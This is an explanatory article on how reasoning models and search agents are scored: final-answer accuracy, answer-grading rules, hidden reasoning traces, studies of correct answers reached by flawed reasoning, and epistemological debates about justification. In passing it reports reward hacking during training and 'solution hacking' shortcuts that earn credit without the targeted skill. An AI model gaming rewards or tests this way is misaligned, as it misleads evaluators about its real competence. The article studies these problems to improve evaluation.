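# Final-answer accuracy and the assessment of reasoning traces in AI models

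## How reasoning models are scored, and what a trace contains

Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which an AI system's final answer matches the accepted one, whatever came before it. It is the usual score for language models that reason in writing or search the web before answering, and developers tend to put it at the top of their announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for one of the strongest current models, leads with figures such as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

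A trace records how a system reached its answer: the written reasoning, the searches and other tool calls, their results, and the answer itself. A growing number of researchers want evaluators to score the trace as well as the final answer. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* that a system can achieve high accuracy while making unsupported claims and failing to notice gaps in its own knowledge. They propose measuring "epistemic competence", roughly the ability to gather, weigh and act on evidence in a justified way. Other researchers doubt that a trace is good enough evidence for such an assessment.

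### Reasoning models and search agents

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It breaks up the problem, tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts over. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, puts the length of this working at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

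*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity theory to explain why writing out intermediate steps helps a model. A single pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, but many problems need more steps as they get bigger. A model that writes down a partial result can condition its next step on it, and so take as many steps as the problem needs. In an idealised setting, a transformer (the standard network design for language models) with *t* written steps can carry out any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine. This is a reason to expect that a model does at least some of its computation through the text it writes.

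Developers teach the habit largely through reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, documented the method for an early version of its model called R1-Zero. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. What the reasoning said made no difference to the reward. For each question the training program drew 16 outputs and compared each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

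$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and all 16 use the markers properly. The format reward is then the same for every output and cancels out. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets $A_i = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training pushes the model towards the correct outputs and away from the wrong ones. $A_i$ applies to the whole output, so a correct answer that follows an error gets the same +1.73 as one that follows a clean derivation.

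With this crude signal, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-AI used a rule that checks the final answer because it is harder to fool than a neural network that grades the answer or the steps. In large-scale training, such networks proved open to "reward hacking", meaning that the model being trained found ways to score well without doing the task well.

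A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, searching and reading results before it answers. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a widely studied example in *Search-R1*. They prompt the model to reason whenever it receives new information, and to write a query between special markers if it lacks information it needs. When the closing marker appears, a program pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes a marked answer or runs out of permitted actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a stock message that the action was wrong and the model should rethink.

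Search-R1 bases its reward only on whether the final answer matches the key, with no separate reward for a good query, a useful page or a sound inference. Training skips the retrieved text so that the model does not learn to imitate text it did not write. Across seven question-answering datasets, this method improved on systems that retrieve passages and feed them to the model, by a relative 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 3 billion. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes such outcome rewards as the main method in earlier search-agent training.

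### What a trace contains

"In which country was the composer of the opera *The Salt Road* born?" is an invented example of a "two-hop" question, since the agent must find the composer before it can look for the birthplace. A trace might run as follows.

| Turn | Reasoning | Search | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find out who composed *The Salt Road*. | Salt Road opera composer | Programme note: "*The Salt Road*, an opera by Ilse Maren, opened in 1987." | |
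| 2 | The composer is Ilse Maren. Next I need Maren's birthplace. | Ilse Maren composer birthplace | Biography: "Born in Riga, Latvia, Maren trained in Vienna." | |
| 3 | The biography gives Riga, which is in Latvia. | | | Latvia |

Shao and colleagues write a trace as a sequence of turns, $\mathcal{T} = \langle \tau_1, \tau_2, \dots, \tau_T \rangle$. Every turn before the last is a tuple of reasoning, search and evidence, $\tau_t = \langle r_t, s_t, e_t \rangle$, and the last contains reasoning and an answer, $\tau_T = \langle r_T, a_T \rangle$. The opera trace has $T = 3$ and eight steps. Real traces from small agents are of similar length. The 28,493 that Shao and colleagues evaluated contain 283,950 steps, or about ten each. A reasoning model that does not search produces only the final pair.

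The model writes $r_t$, $s_t$ and $a_T$, while the search engine supplies $e_t$. The log therefore shows what the agent searched for and what came back. It is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the reasoning the model writes may not reflect what produced that answer.

Conventions for describing traces vary, which matters when comparing results. *OASES* (2026) counts only the search turns, so the same opera trace would have $T = 2$ and its last piece of reasoning would have index $T+1$. It also tracks a "search state", the information available to the agent after each search, starting from the question alone. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, study agents that analyse data files. Their formal trajectory lists only actions and the resulting observations, with no separate entry for written reasoning.

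### How much of a trace outsiders can read

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read all of its output. The blog post *What is reasoning* gives the example of gpt-oss, a family of such models from OpenAI whose reasoning appears as ordinary text in a separate channel before the final answer.

Developers using the leading closed models can get summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, documentation that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes. On the newer models the summary is off by default, and the reasoning field comes back empty, alongside an encrypted copy of the full text that only Anthropic's servers can use. Requests to reveal the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and offers summaries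 to developers who opt in, according to its guide to the GPT-5.5 generation. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, also describes summaries.

Developers used to have wider access to models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models switched to summaries. Anthropic says it summarises partly to prevent misuse. Google made a similar change to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers who had used the raw text to find where an answer went wrong complained, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*.

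In the notation above, an outsider who runs the search tool can record $s_t$, $e_t$ and $a_T$ in full, but sees $r_t$ only as a paraphrase or not at all. Labels on such a paraphrase describe one model's account of another model's reasoning. This may partly explain why trace studies rely on small open models. Shao and colleagues, for example, used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, and agents that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning.

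### Marking the answer

The usual score needs only $a_T$ and an answer key. The simplest rule is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is identical to an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. Graders first remove differences that should not count, such as capitalization and punctuation. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, also ignores "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match is harsh on small differences in wording. If the key is "Latvia" and the agent answers "Riga, Latvia", it scores 0. The F1 score softens this by counting shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, here 1 of 2. Recall is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer, here 1 of 1. F1 combines them:

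$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

"Not Latvia" also scores 0.67, because F1 does not measure meaning. People lose points under these rules too. When *SQuAD* scored one human answer to each question against the other human answers, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential phrases, as when one person wrote "movement of the monsoon trough" and another wrote "monsoon trough".

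Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured the damage on answers that human annotators had checked for factual correctness. In a pilot with 141 answers, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, cut the rejections to 19 but let 2 wrong answers through. They then tested more graders on fresh answers from five older systems, including GPT-4 and New Bing:

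| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Yes/no LLM judge with the key | 20% | 3% |

The high error figures for exact match probably reflect chatbots' habit of answering in sentences. Whatever the cause, most of the errors are correct answers marked wrong, so accuracy based on exact match usually underestimates how often the system was right.

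The last row of the table is an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output. Judges have become common for harder search benchmarks such as BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that these questions are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart, reprints the judge's instructions. The judge must extract the final answer from the response and decide whether it matches the key, allowing a small margin for numbers. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for any other answer. Such a judge therefore still measures accuracy, though it allows more variation in wording, and any mistakes in the key carry over into its scores. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but right according to human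 annotators. Judges given only the references gave these answers an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges given independently retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

### Four things an evaluator can examine

Better marking makes accuracy a better measure of whether the answer is right, but accuracy still doesn't measure how the system reached that answer. To assess that, an evaluator has to look beyond accuracy and can examine broadly four things, including the answer itself.

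| Object | What the evaluator needs | In the opera example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | A key | Does "Latvia" match? |
| The trace | The recorded steps | Does the biography support the claim about Riga? |
| The change in behaviour when inputs change | The means to edit the evidence and rerun the agent | If the biography gives Tartu, Estonia, does the answer become "Estonia"? |
| The model's internal activity | The network's internal states, and a way to interpret them | Do those states already point to Latvia before the first search? |

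The third row covers several kinds of test. Zhang and Li distinguish two of them. One compares accuracy with and without the data, which gives an average over a whole benchmark. The other edits the data behind a single question. An evaluator can learn about an answer from an edit only if they know what the right response to the edit would be. In the opera case, this is easy to know as long as no other page in the search results still mentions Riga.

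Researchers disagree about what can be concluded from final-answer accuracy and from reasoning traces. Accuracy is easy to measure because a program can often check the answer, and someone who only wants the right answer may not care about anything else. Nwadike and colleagues hold that accuracy offers little help in diagnosing why a model succeeds or fails. They prefer written traces to hidden internal states because an observer can check them, but they still want evaluators to test whether a trace is valid and whether it is faithful to the process behind the answer. Zhang and Li object that even a flawless trace comes from a single run. Two agents could produce the same steps and the same answer on the original evidence, yet only one of them would change its answer if the evidence changed.

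## What a correct final answer shows, and what it does not

The argument against relying on accuracy alone resembles the familiar worry that a student can get an exam question right for bad reasons. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A system can reach the same correct answer by deriving it, recalling it, eliminating the alternatives, taking a shortcut, or making errors that cancel out.
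2. These routes fare differently on new problems.
3. An accuracy score cannot tell them apart.
4. So accuracy alone does not establish good reasoning.

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives an example of cancelling errors. The question is "What is 15% of 80?" The model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15 and writes down 12. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model has made two mistakes, and the second happens to repair the first. It is easy to think of other routes to 12:

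| Route | How it gets to 12 | What it gives for 15% of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 80 × 0.15 = 12 | 9, correct |
| Recall | The training data contained the question and its answer | Nothing useful, unless the data contained this question too |
| Elimination | The options are 8, 12, 20 and 95. Since 10% is 8 and 20% is 16, only 12 fits | 9, if no other option lies between 6 and 12 |
| Shortcut | Try 10, 11 and 12, and stop when dividing by 80 gives 0.15 | 9, correct |
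| Cancelling errors | 80 × 0.2, miscalculated as 12 | 12, unless another slip happens to repair it |

Elimination and trial and error are sound methods here, as is derivation. The argument requires only that some ways of reaching a right answer would fail if the question changed.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways of answering a benchmark question. Memorization is reproducing previously seen text almost word for word. Comprehension, as they use the term, is answering from learned associations, which still work when the wording changes but involve no step-by-step search. Reasoning is searching through intermediate ideas until they connect the question to an answer.

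One of their examples of memorization is a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. It asks which fallacy consists in arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and the answer is "appeal to ignorance". Someone who didn't know the term could hardly work it out from the question, so a correct answer mostly shows that the model knows a definition. Their reasoning example comes from LogiQA, a test of logical reading. In it, a report concludes that a special education programme would help all children because it helped the children in a study. The solver must pick the option that exposes the gap in this argument, which is that many of the other children have already had some other education.

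The three labels describe ways of answering, though, and a question doesn't determine which one a model uses. If the LogiQA item and its answer were in the training data, a model could recall the letter D without reasoning, a problem Nwadike and colleagues call dataset contamination. They distinguish this from task contamination, where the model has trained on many questions of the same type. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason about the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may need little more than a familiar pattern to solve the next.

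Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found signs that a 4-billion-parameter model was recalling answers. They had it answer competition problems without written reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, the list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. On AIME, one of the benchmarks, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time.

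Mang and colleagues were especially interested in "miracle steps", where a solution jumps from confused working to the correct expression. In one case, the model's equation gave *x* = −827, and the next line stated the correct value, 73. The correct answer was on the list of 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where the model had made a miracle step, compared with 63% of those it had got right through other flawed reasoning. This fits the idea that the model already had the answer available. Mang and colleagues accept that the link is only a correlation. Having the correct answer among 64 candidates also doesn't show that the model knew it was correct.

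### How common flawed reasoning is

Advani tried to measure how often small models are right for the wrong reasons. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require facts from several documents, which produced 10,734 traces. Three language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the majority decided. The Reasoning Integrity Score of a trace with $n$ steps is the average of its step scores $s_i$:

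$$\text{RIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Advani counts a trace as flawed if it scores below 0.8. After trying cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.9, Advani judged that 0.8 best balanced catching flawed traces and avoiding false alarms. By this standard, the traces were flawed for 50% of the correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55% from Llama-3-8B and 69% from Qwen-2.5-7B.

Under this cutoff, whether one error makes a solution count as flawed depends on how many steps the solution has. One wrong step out of four gives 0.75, which counts as flawed, while one out of five gives exactly 0.8 and passes. A two-step solution with a single partial flaw fails, but a ten-step solution with one fatal error scores 0.9 and passes. The argument in a "flawed" solution may therefore still hold. The three language models used as judges agreed reasonably well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect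 agreement), but they could still differ from an expert.

Mang and colleagues tested stronger models, giving four of the leading models of 2025 one attempt at each of 32 competition questions. Human annotators then checked the solutions for "false positives", meaning correct answers with unsound reasoning. They found 4 among GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 among Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 among Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 among o4-mini's 25.

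These figures are not base rates, because Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that are unusually easy to get right for bad reasons. Their small baseline model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and every one of its correct answers was a false positive. The o4-mini figure may also be too high because that model wrote so tersely that annotators struggled to follow its working. Many of the errors were lapses in rigour, such as when GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering that a denominator might be zero.

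In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They used physicists' annotations and a separate review by language models to find the first false step, if any, in each of the 237 solutions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. In 8 of these, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an approach it later dropped. In 7 others the error was in a side remark, and in another 7 it was a calculation slip that couldn't change the answer. Only 2 of the 154 solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

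*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) reports much higher rates. The study looked for "solution hacking", where a model gets the right answer by guessing, searching or enumerating instead of using the skill that the question targets. Across eleven models on hard science and mathematics problems, the share of correct answers that were hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which was included as a deliberately weak comparison. The share for GPT-5.5 was 21%. Hacks made up 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on easy problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

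One of Ren and colleagues' examples shows that the label "hack" can be debatable. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is that number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it used a numerical search instead of the expected number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is right, and the model's argument is complete even if the question setter hoped for a different one.

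There is also a problem with the automatic judge behind these rates. In a sample that experts had labelled, it missed 39% of the hacks and falsely flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, since misses outnumbered false alarms. But that depends on how common hacks are. If the true rate is $p$, a judge with these error rates would report

$$0.61\,p + 0.17\,(1-p)$$

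The judge would report a true rate of 50% as 39% and a true rate of 10% as 21%, so it overstates rates below about 30%. Its error rates clearly vary with the material, since it flagged almost nothing on easy problems, but "lower bound" is still too strong a description of the reported rates for the stronger models.

| Study | Models | What counts as a flaw | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
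| Advani | Three small models | Average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |
| Mang and colleagues | Four leading models of 2025, on selected questions | Unsound reasoning, according to human annotators | 14–48% |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 | A shortcut in place of the targeted skill | 8–44% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any false step | 16% |
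| Yeadon and colleagues | The same solutions | No valid argument for the answer | 1% |

The models and questions differ, which explains some of the spread. But the last two rows describe the same solutions, and the rate falls from 16% to 1% when the definition changes. The evidence firmly supports the claim that models sometimes reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, but not any single figure for how often they do so.

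Newer models also seem to hack less. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions within three families and found that hacking fell from 50% to 37% of solutions for GPT and from 21% to 13% for Gemini Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50% to 20% over three versions, then rose to 35% with version 4.8.

### Whether the route matters on new problems

Prevalence figures describe what happened on one set of questions. The second premise is a prediction about other questions, and how plausible it is depends on how the model reached its answer.

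Some faulty methods that reach the correct answer would clearly fail on a slightly different question. Mang and colleagues describe a problem where the correct probability is 7/22 and a faulty method gives 9/20. The required answer was the sum of numerator and denominator, which is 29 either way. If the question had asked for the probability itself, the faulty method's answer would have been marked wrong. One of the two failed arguments in the physics study is similar. The problem was to count the eigenvalues of a certain system that lie below 14. The model's solution relied on the false claim that the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs, and counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The two non-zero eigenvalues below 14 are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but the total is still three. If the threshold had been 11.82, the correct count would have been two, which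 is impossible if the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs.

Other unorthodox methods would work well on similar problems. Searching near the sixth root should work for any product of six consecutive primes of that size. Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero is bad practice, but it loses marks only when *x* = 0 affects the answer.

Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. If the models could have derived the answers they had been getting by shortcut, the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts should have gone up. Under the strictest instructions it went down slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, while total accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. This suggests that the models used shortcuts on the hardest problems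 mostly because they could not solve those problems rigorously.

However, the instructions may also have made the models too cautious. In physics, where few hacks had earned credit, one version of the instructions cut the share of clean correct answers from 26.7% to 20.9%. Another version raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2% on medium-difficulty mathematics, so the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on mathematics problems they could solve properly.

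### What an accuracy score can distinguish

The third premise is true by construction for a single answer, because the grader never checks the reasoning. It is much less certain for accuracy across several tests.

Suppose system A correctly derives the answers to 80 of 100 questions, while system B derives 50 and recalls 30. Both get the other 20 wrong, so both score 80%. On 100 new questions of the same difficulty that neither has seen, A should score about 80% again, and B about 50%. Both tests measure only accuracy, but together they show a difference between the systems that the first test alone did not.

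This is why evaluators work hard to find fresh questions. They can also generate many variants of each question with different names and numbers, which Nwadike and colleagues mention as a check on contamination in school mathematics. A large test also reduces the effect of luck. A model that guessed blindly on AIME would get about one answer in a thousand right, so no model reaches 80% by guessing. These methods still don't expose every bad habit. The model that fails to check whether zero is a solution will keep its score if zero is rarely a solution in the new questions either.

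Accuracy is less useful to someone who wants to know why a system fails. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Running a model many times and combining the answers can reduce random errors, but it doesn't remove a mistake that every run makes. A developer who knows only that a model scored 80% can't tell which kind of error accounts for the other 20%.

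Still, a correct answer is evidence about the steps that led to it. In the physics study, all 83 solutions with wrong answers contained a false step, while 130 of the 154 with correct answers (84%) contained none. Flagging every solution with a wrong answer would therefore catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and raise no false alarms. It would miss the other 24, and the argument against accuracy rests on such cases. But few of the language models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as checkers did better overall, even when they were given the correct answer.

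### The case for accuracy

The argument shows only that accuracy alone doesn't establish good reasoning. Accuracy may still be the best single measure available, and there are good reasons to think it often is.

Final-answer accuracy takes little time or labour to measure. A program can mark thousands of short answers in seconds, whereas Yeadon and colleagues had the resources for physicists to annotate only 174 of their 237 solutions. Final-answer accuracy is also easier to compare across studies, because people mostly agree on whether an answer is right. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but they named the same step as the first error only 43% of the time.

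Persuasive reasoning also has no effect on a program that only compares two numbers, but it can sway language models that check reasoning. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes checkers that repeated a flawed piece of reasoning and then approved it. Yeadon and colleagues produced a more dramatic failure by telling the checking models that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. In 177 cases, a checker had previously identified the exact step where the solution went wrong. Given the false assurance, the checkers passed 98 of them as free of errors.

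Grading written reasoning is difficult for these models even when nobody misleads them. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), no model matched the experts' marks more than 38% of the time, while human graders matched each other's marks 82% of the time. Human students wrote the solutions, so the gap may be smaller for solutions that models write.

Answer keys contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged that 16 had a wrong or physically defective reference answer. But when an expert finds and corrects a bad answer, that one correction applies to every system tested. Nwadike and colleagues note that such corrections can change headline scores and even the ranking of models.

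New problems make recall less likely, but a system's score can still depend on someone choosing among its attempts. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, which Anthropic (2026) described as a genuinely held-out test of frontier AI. OpenAI claimed to have solved 6 of the 10 problems, but said that for some problems it had used human judgment to select the best of a few attempts. Its result therefore doesn't show how the system would have done without that selection.

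### When the output contains its own justification

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that grading mathematics by final answers is strange, because mathematicians since Euclid have valued proof over assertion. One alternative is to ask for the proof and have a computer check it.

Lean is a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. A proof that passes establishes the theorem, whether the model found it by insight, by recall or after a million failed attempts.

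A proof is the limiting case in this debate, because evaluators who score it are scoring the reasoning itself. Once checked, it doesn't need the answer key or separate argument that a final answer such as "385" would need.

As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, the checker guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. If it does not, the theorem is true but does not answer that problem. Readers also need to look for the word "sorry", which marks a missing part of a Lean proof.

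OpenAI's recent mathematics release shows why such checking is useful. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company published the manuscripts on October 6, 2026, with progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. A sign error is easy to overlook, but Lean would catch it if it was in the proof rather than in the translated statement.

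Even a checked proof is evidence only about its theorem, not about the system's reasoning in general. Most questions, such as whether an opera's composer was born in Latvia, can't be settled by formal proof.

### When the route matters most

How much the second premise matters depends on how someone will use the accuracy score. If the questions in use closely resemble the test and only the answers matter, a system that scores 95% by odd methods is still right 95% of the time.

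If a biographer later corrects the opera composer's birthplace to Estonia, a search agent that answers from memory will still give "Latvia". Researchers edit the evidence in some tests to try to expose this habit before it causes a mistake.

The reasoning also matters when there is no answer key, as with open research problems. A good record on questions with known answers gives some reason to trust a new answer, but only if the system's methods carry over. Without a machine-checked proof or an independent test of the result, the argument is the main thing left to examine.

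Finally, some users need the reasons as well as the answer. In the other failed physics argument, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the mute lowers it, but argued from the fall in amplitude, a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The answer would be enough for an instrument maker who only wanted to know the direction, but one who relied on the explanation to design a better mute would be adjusting the wrong thing.

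## Epistemic competence, and how it differs from being right

Evaluators who want to score more than the final answer must specify what else a good system should have. Shao and colleagues choose epistemic competence, which they define as the ability to acquire, evaluate and act on knowledge reliably and in a justified way. In the opera example, a search agent acquires knowledge by looking for Ilse Maren's biography. It evaluates the page it finds by checking, for instance, that it is about the composer and not someone else with the same name. It acts well if it responds once the page answers the question, and otherwise keeps looking or admits it doesn't know.

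Shao and colleagues credit the definition to an introduction to epistemic cognition by Greene, Sandoval and Bråten (2016) and an article by Coeckelbergh (2023) on democracy and AI. They based what they measure on their experience of labelling 190 traces, when they noticed that agents differed in how well the evidence supported their reasoning, in how they responded to poor search results and in when they chose to answer. They treat these as three competencies that make up epistemic competence.

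Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define the term a little differently, as an ability to understand and evaluate knowledge in different domains, which includes judging how reliable evidence is. Shao and colleagues' three competencies don't clearly cover judging reliability, so an agent that relied on a clear, complete but false biography could do well on all three.

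### Accuracy, reliability, calibration and ability

A belief can be true by luck. In a stock example from philosophy, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes, correctly, that it is three o'clock.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a case in which Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. Smith's belief is true and justified, but Gettier argues that Smith doesn't know it. So a reasoner can be competent and correct without being correct because of that competence.

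*Knowing full well* (Sosa, 2008) distinguishes success from skill using the example of an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa thinks knowledge, at its basic level, is apt belief. He also allows that bridges and thermostats can perform well or badly, so we can apply the terms to a search agent without deciding whether it has beliefs.

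| What the agent does | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the composer's biography and answers "Latvia" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads about a Latvian-born namesake, with nothing on the page to reveal the mix-up | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads about a Latvian-born namesake and misses the word "painter" | Yes | No | No |
| Reads the right biography, which misprints the birthplace as Tartu, Estonia | No | Yes | No |

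The first three agents get full marks for final-answer accuracy, and the last gets none. Under a good measure of epistemic competence, only the agent that missed the word "painter" would lose marks.

Long-run reliability also seems different from competence. An agent that always answers from memory might be right 95% of the time. But if it finds a page correcting Maren's birthplace and repeats the old answer anyway, it has handled the evidence badly despite its good record. This contrast is the most disputed, because some philosophers think a good enough record is all that justification requires.

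A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its results, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. An agent that gets 60% of questions right overall and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, though it can't tell a well-supported answer from a guess. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a different problem, where a model's internal probabilities match its accuracy but it states every answer flatly, so users never learn which ones are doubtful. Shao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean answering when, and only when, the evidence is good enough, which is more clearly called evidence-aligned answering.

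A system can have great general ability but little epistemic competence. A model that solves hard mathematics problems might rely on the first web page it finds, while a weaker model might check who wrote the page. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that when benchmarks assess only outputs, skill with language can be mistaken for skill with evidence.

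### Does a good record make a process sound?

The philosophical case for scoring traces is that a result is justified only if the process behind it was sound. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) imagines someone who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Mathematical truths are necessary, so the belief couldn't have been false, but it still isn't justified.

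On one view, a reasoning process is sound only if the reasoner has good reasons and can see that they are good. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes roughly this view. It defends "reflective knowledge" as the standard for both humans and machines, and objects to merely relying on a reliable process to supply the truth.

Goldman's own answer, process reliabilism, is that sound processes tend to produce true beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization are bad because they often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly don't. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because close, careful looking is more reliable.

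On this view, people don't have to be able to explain why their beliefs are justified. A belief can still be justified after they have forgotten the evidence for it, as long as the evidence was good and their memory is reliable. If this view is right, a missing explanation in a trace doesn't prove that the justification is missing.

Goldman does care about the steps, though. Good reasoning can give false conclusions when it starts from false premises, so Goldman asks only that reasoning be "conditionally reliable", meaning that it usually gives true outputs from true inputs. For the conclusion to be justified, the inputs must be justified too. Goldman also concedes in a note that a series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time.

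The reliabilist reply to trace scoring is that a system's process is sound because it keeps giving true answers, even if the steps look bizarre. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out a version for computers, in which a person is justified in accepting a program's output for a task if and only if the program is reliable for that task.

### Where the reliabilist reply runs into trouble

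A process can be reliable without seeming to justify the beliefs it produces. Goldman considers a world where a benevolent demon arranges for wishes to come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but it seems strange to say that it would justify anything. Goldman offers several replies and isn't sure which is best. One is to count only a process's success in environments that nobody has arranged to fit the beliefs. A benchmark whose answers have leaked into the training data is a milder case of the same problem, and the corresponding remedy is to test on fresh questions. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, discusses the related case of a reliable clairvoyant, whose beliefs many people would also hesitate to call justified.

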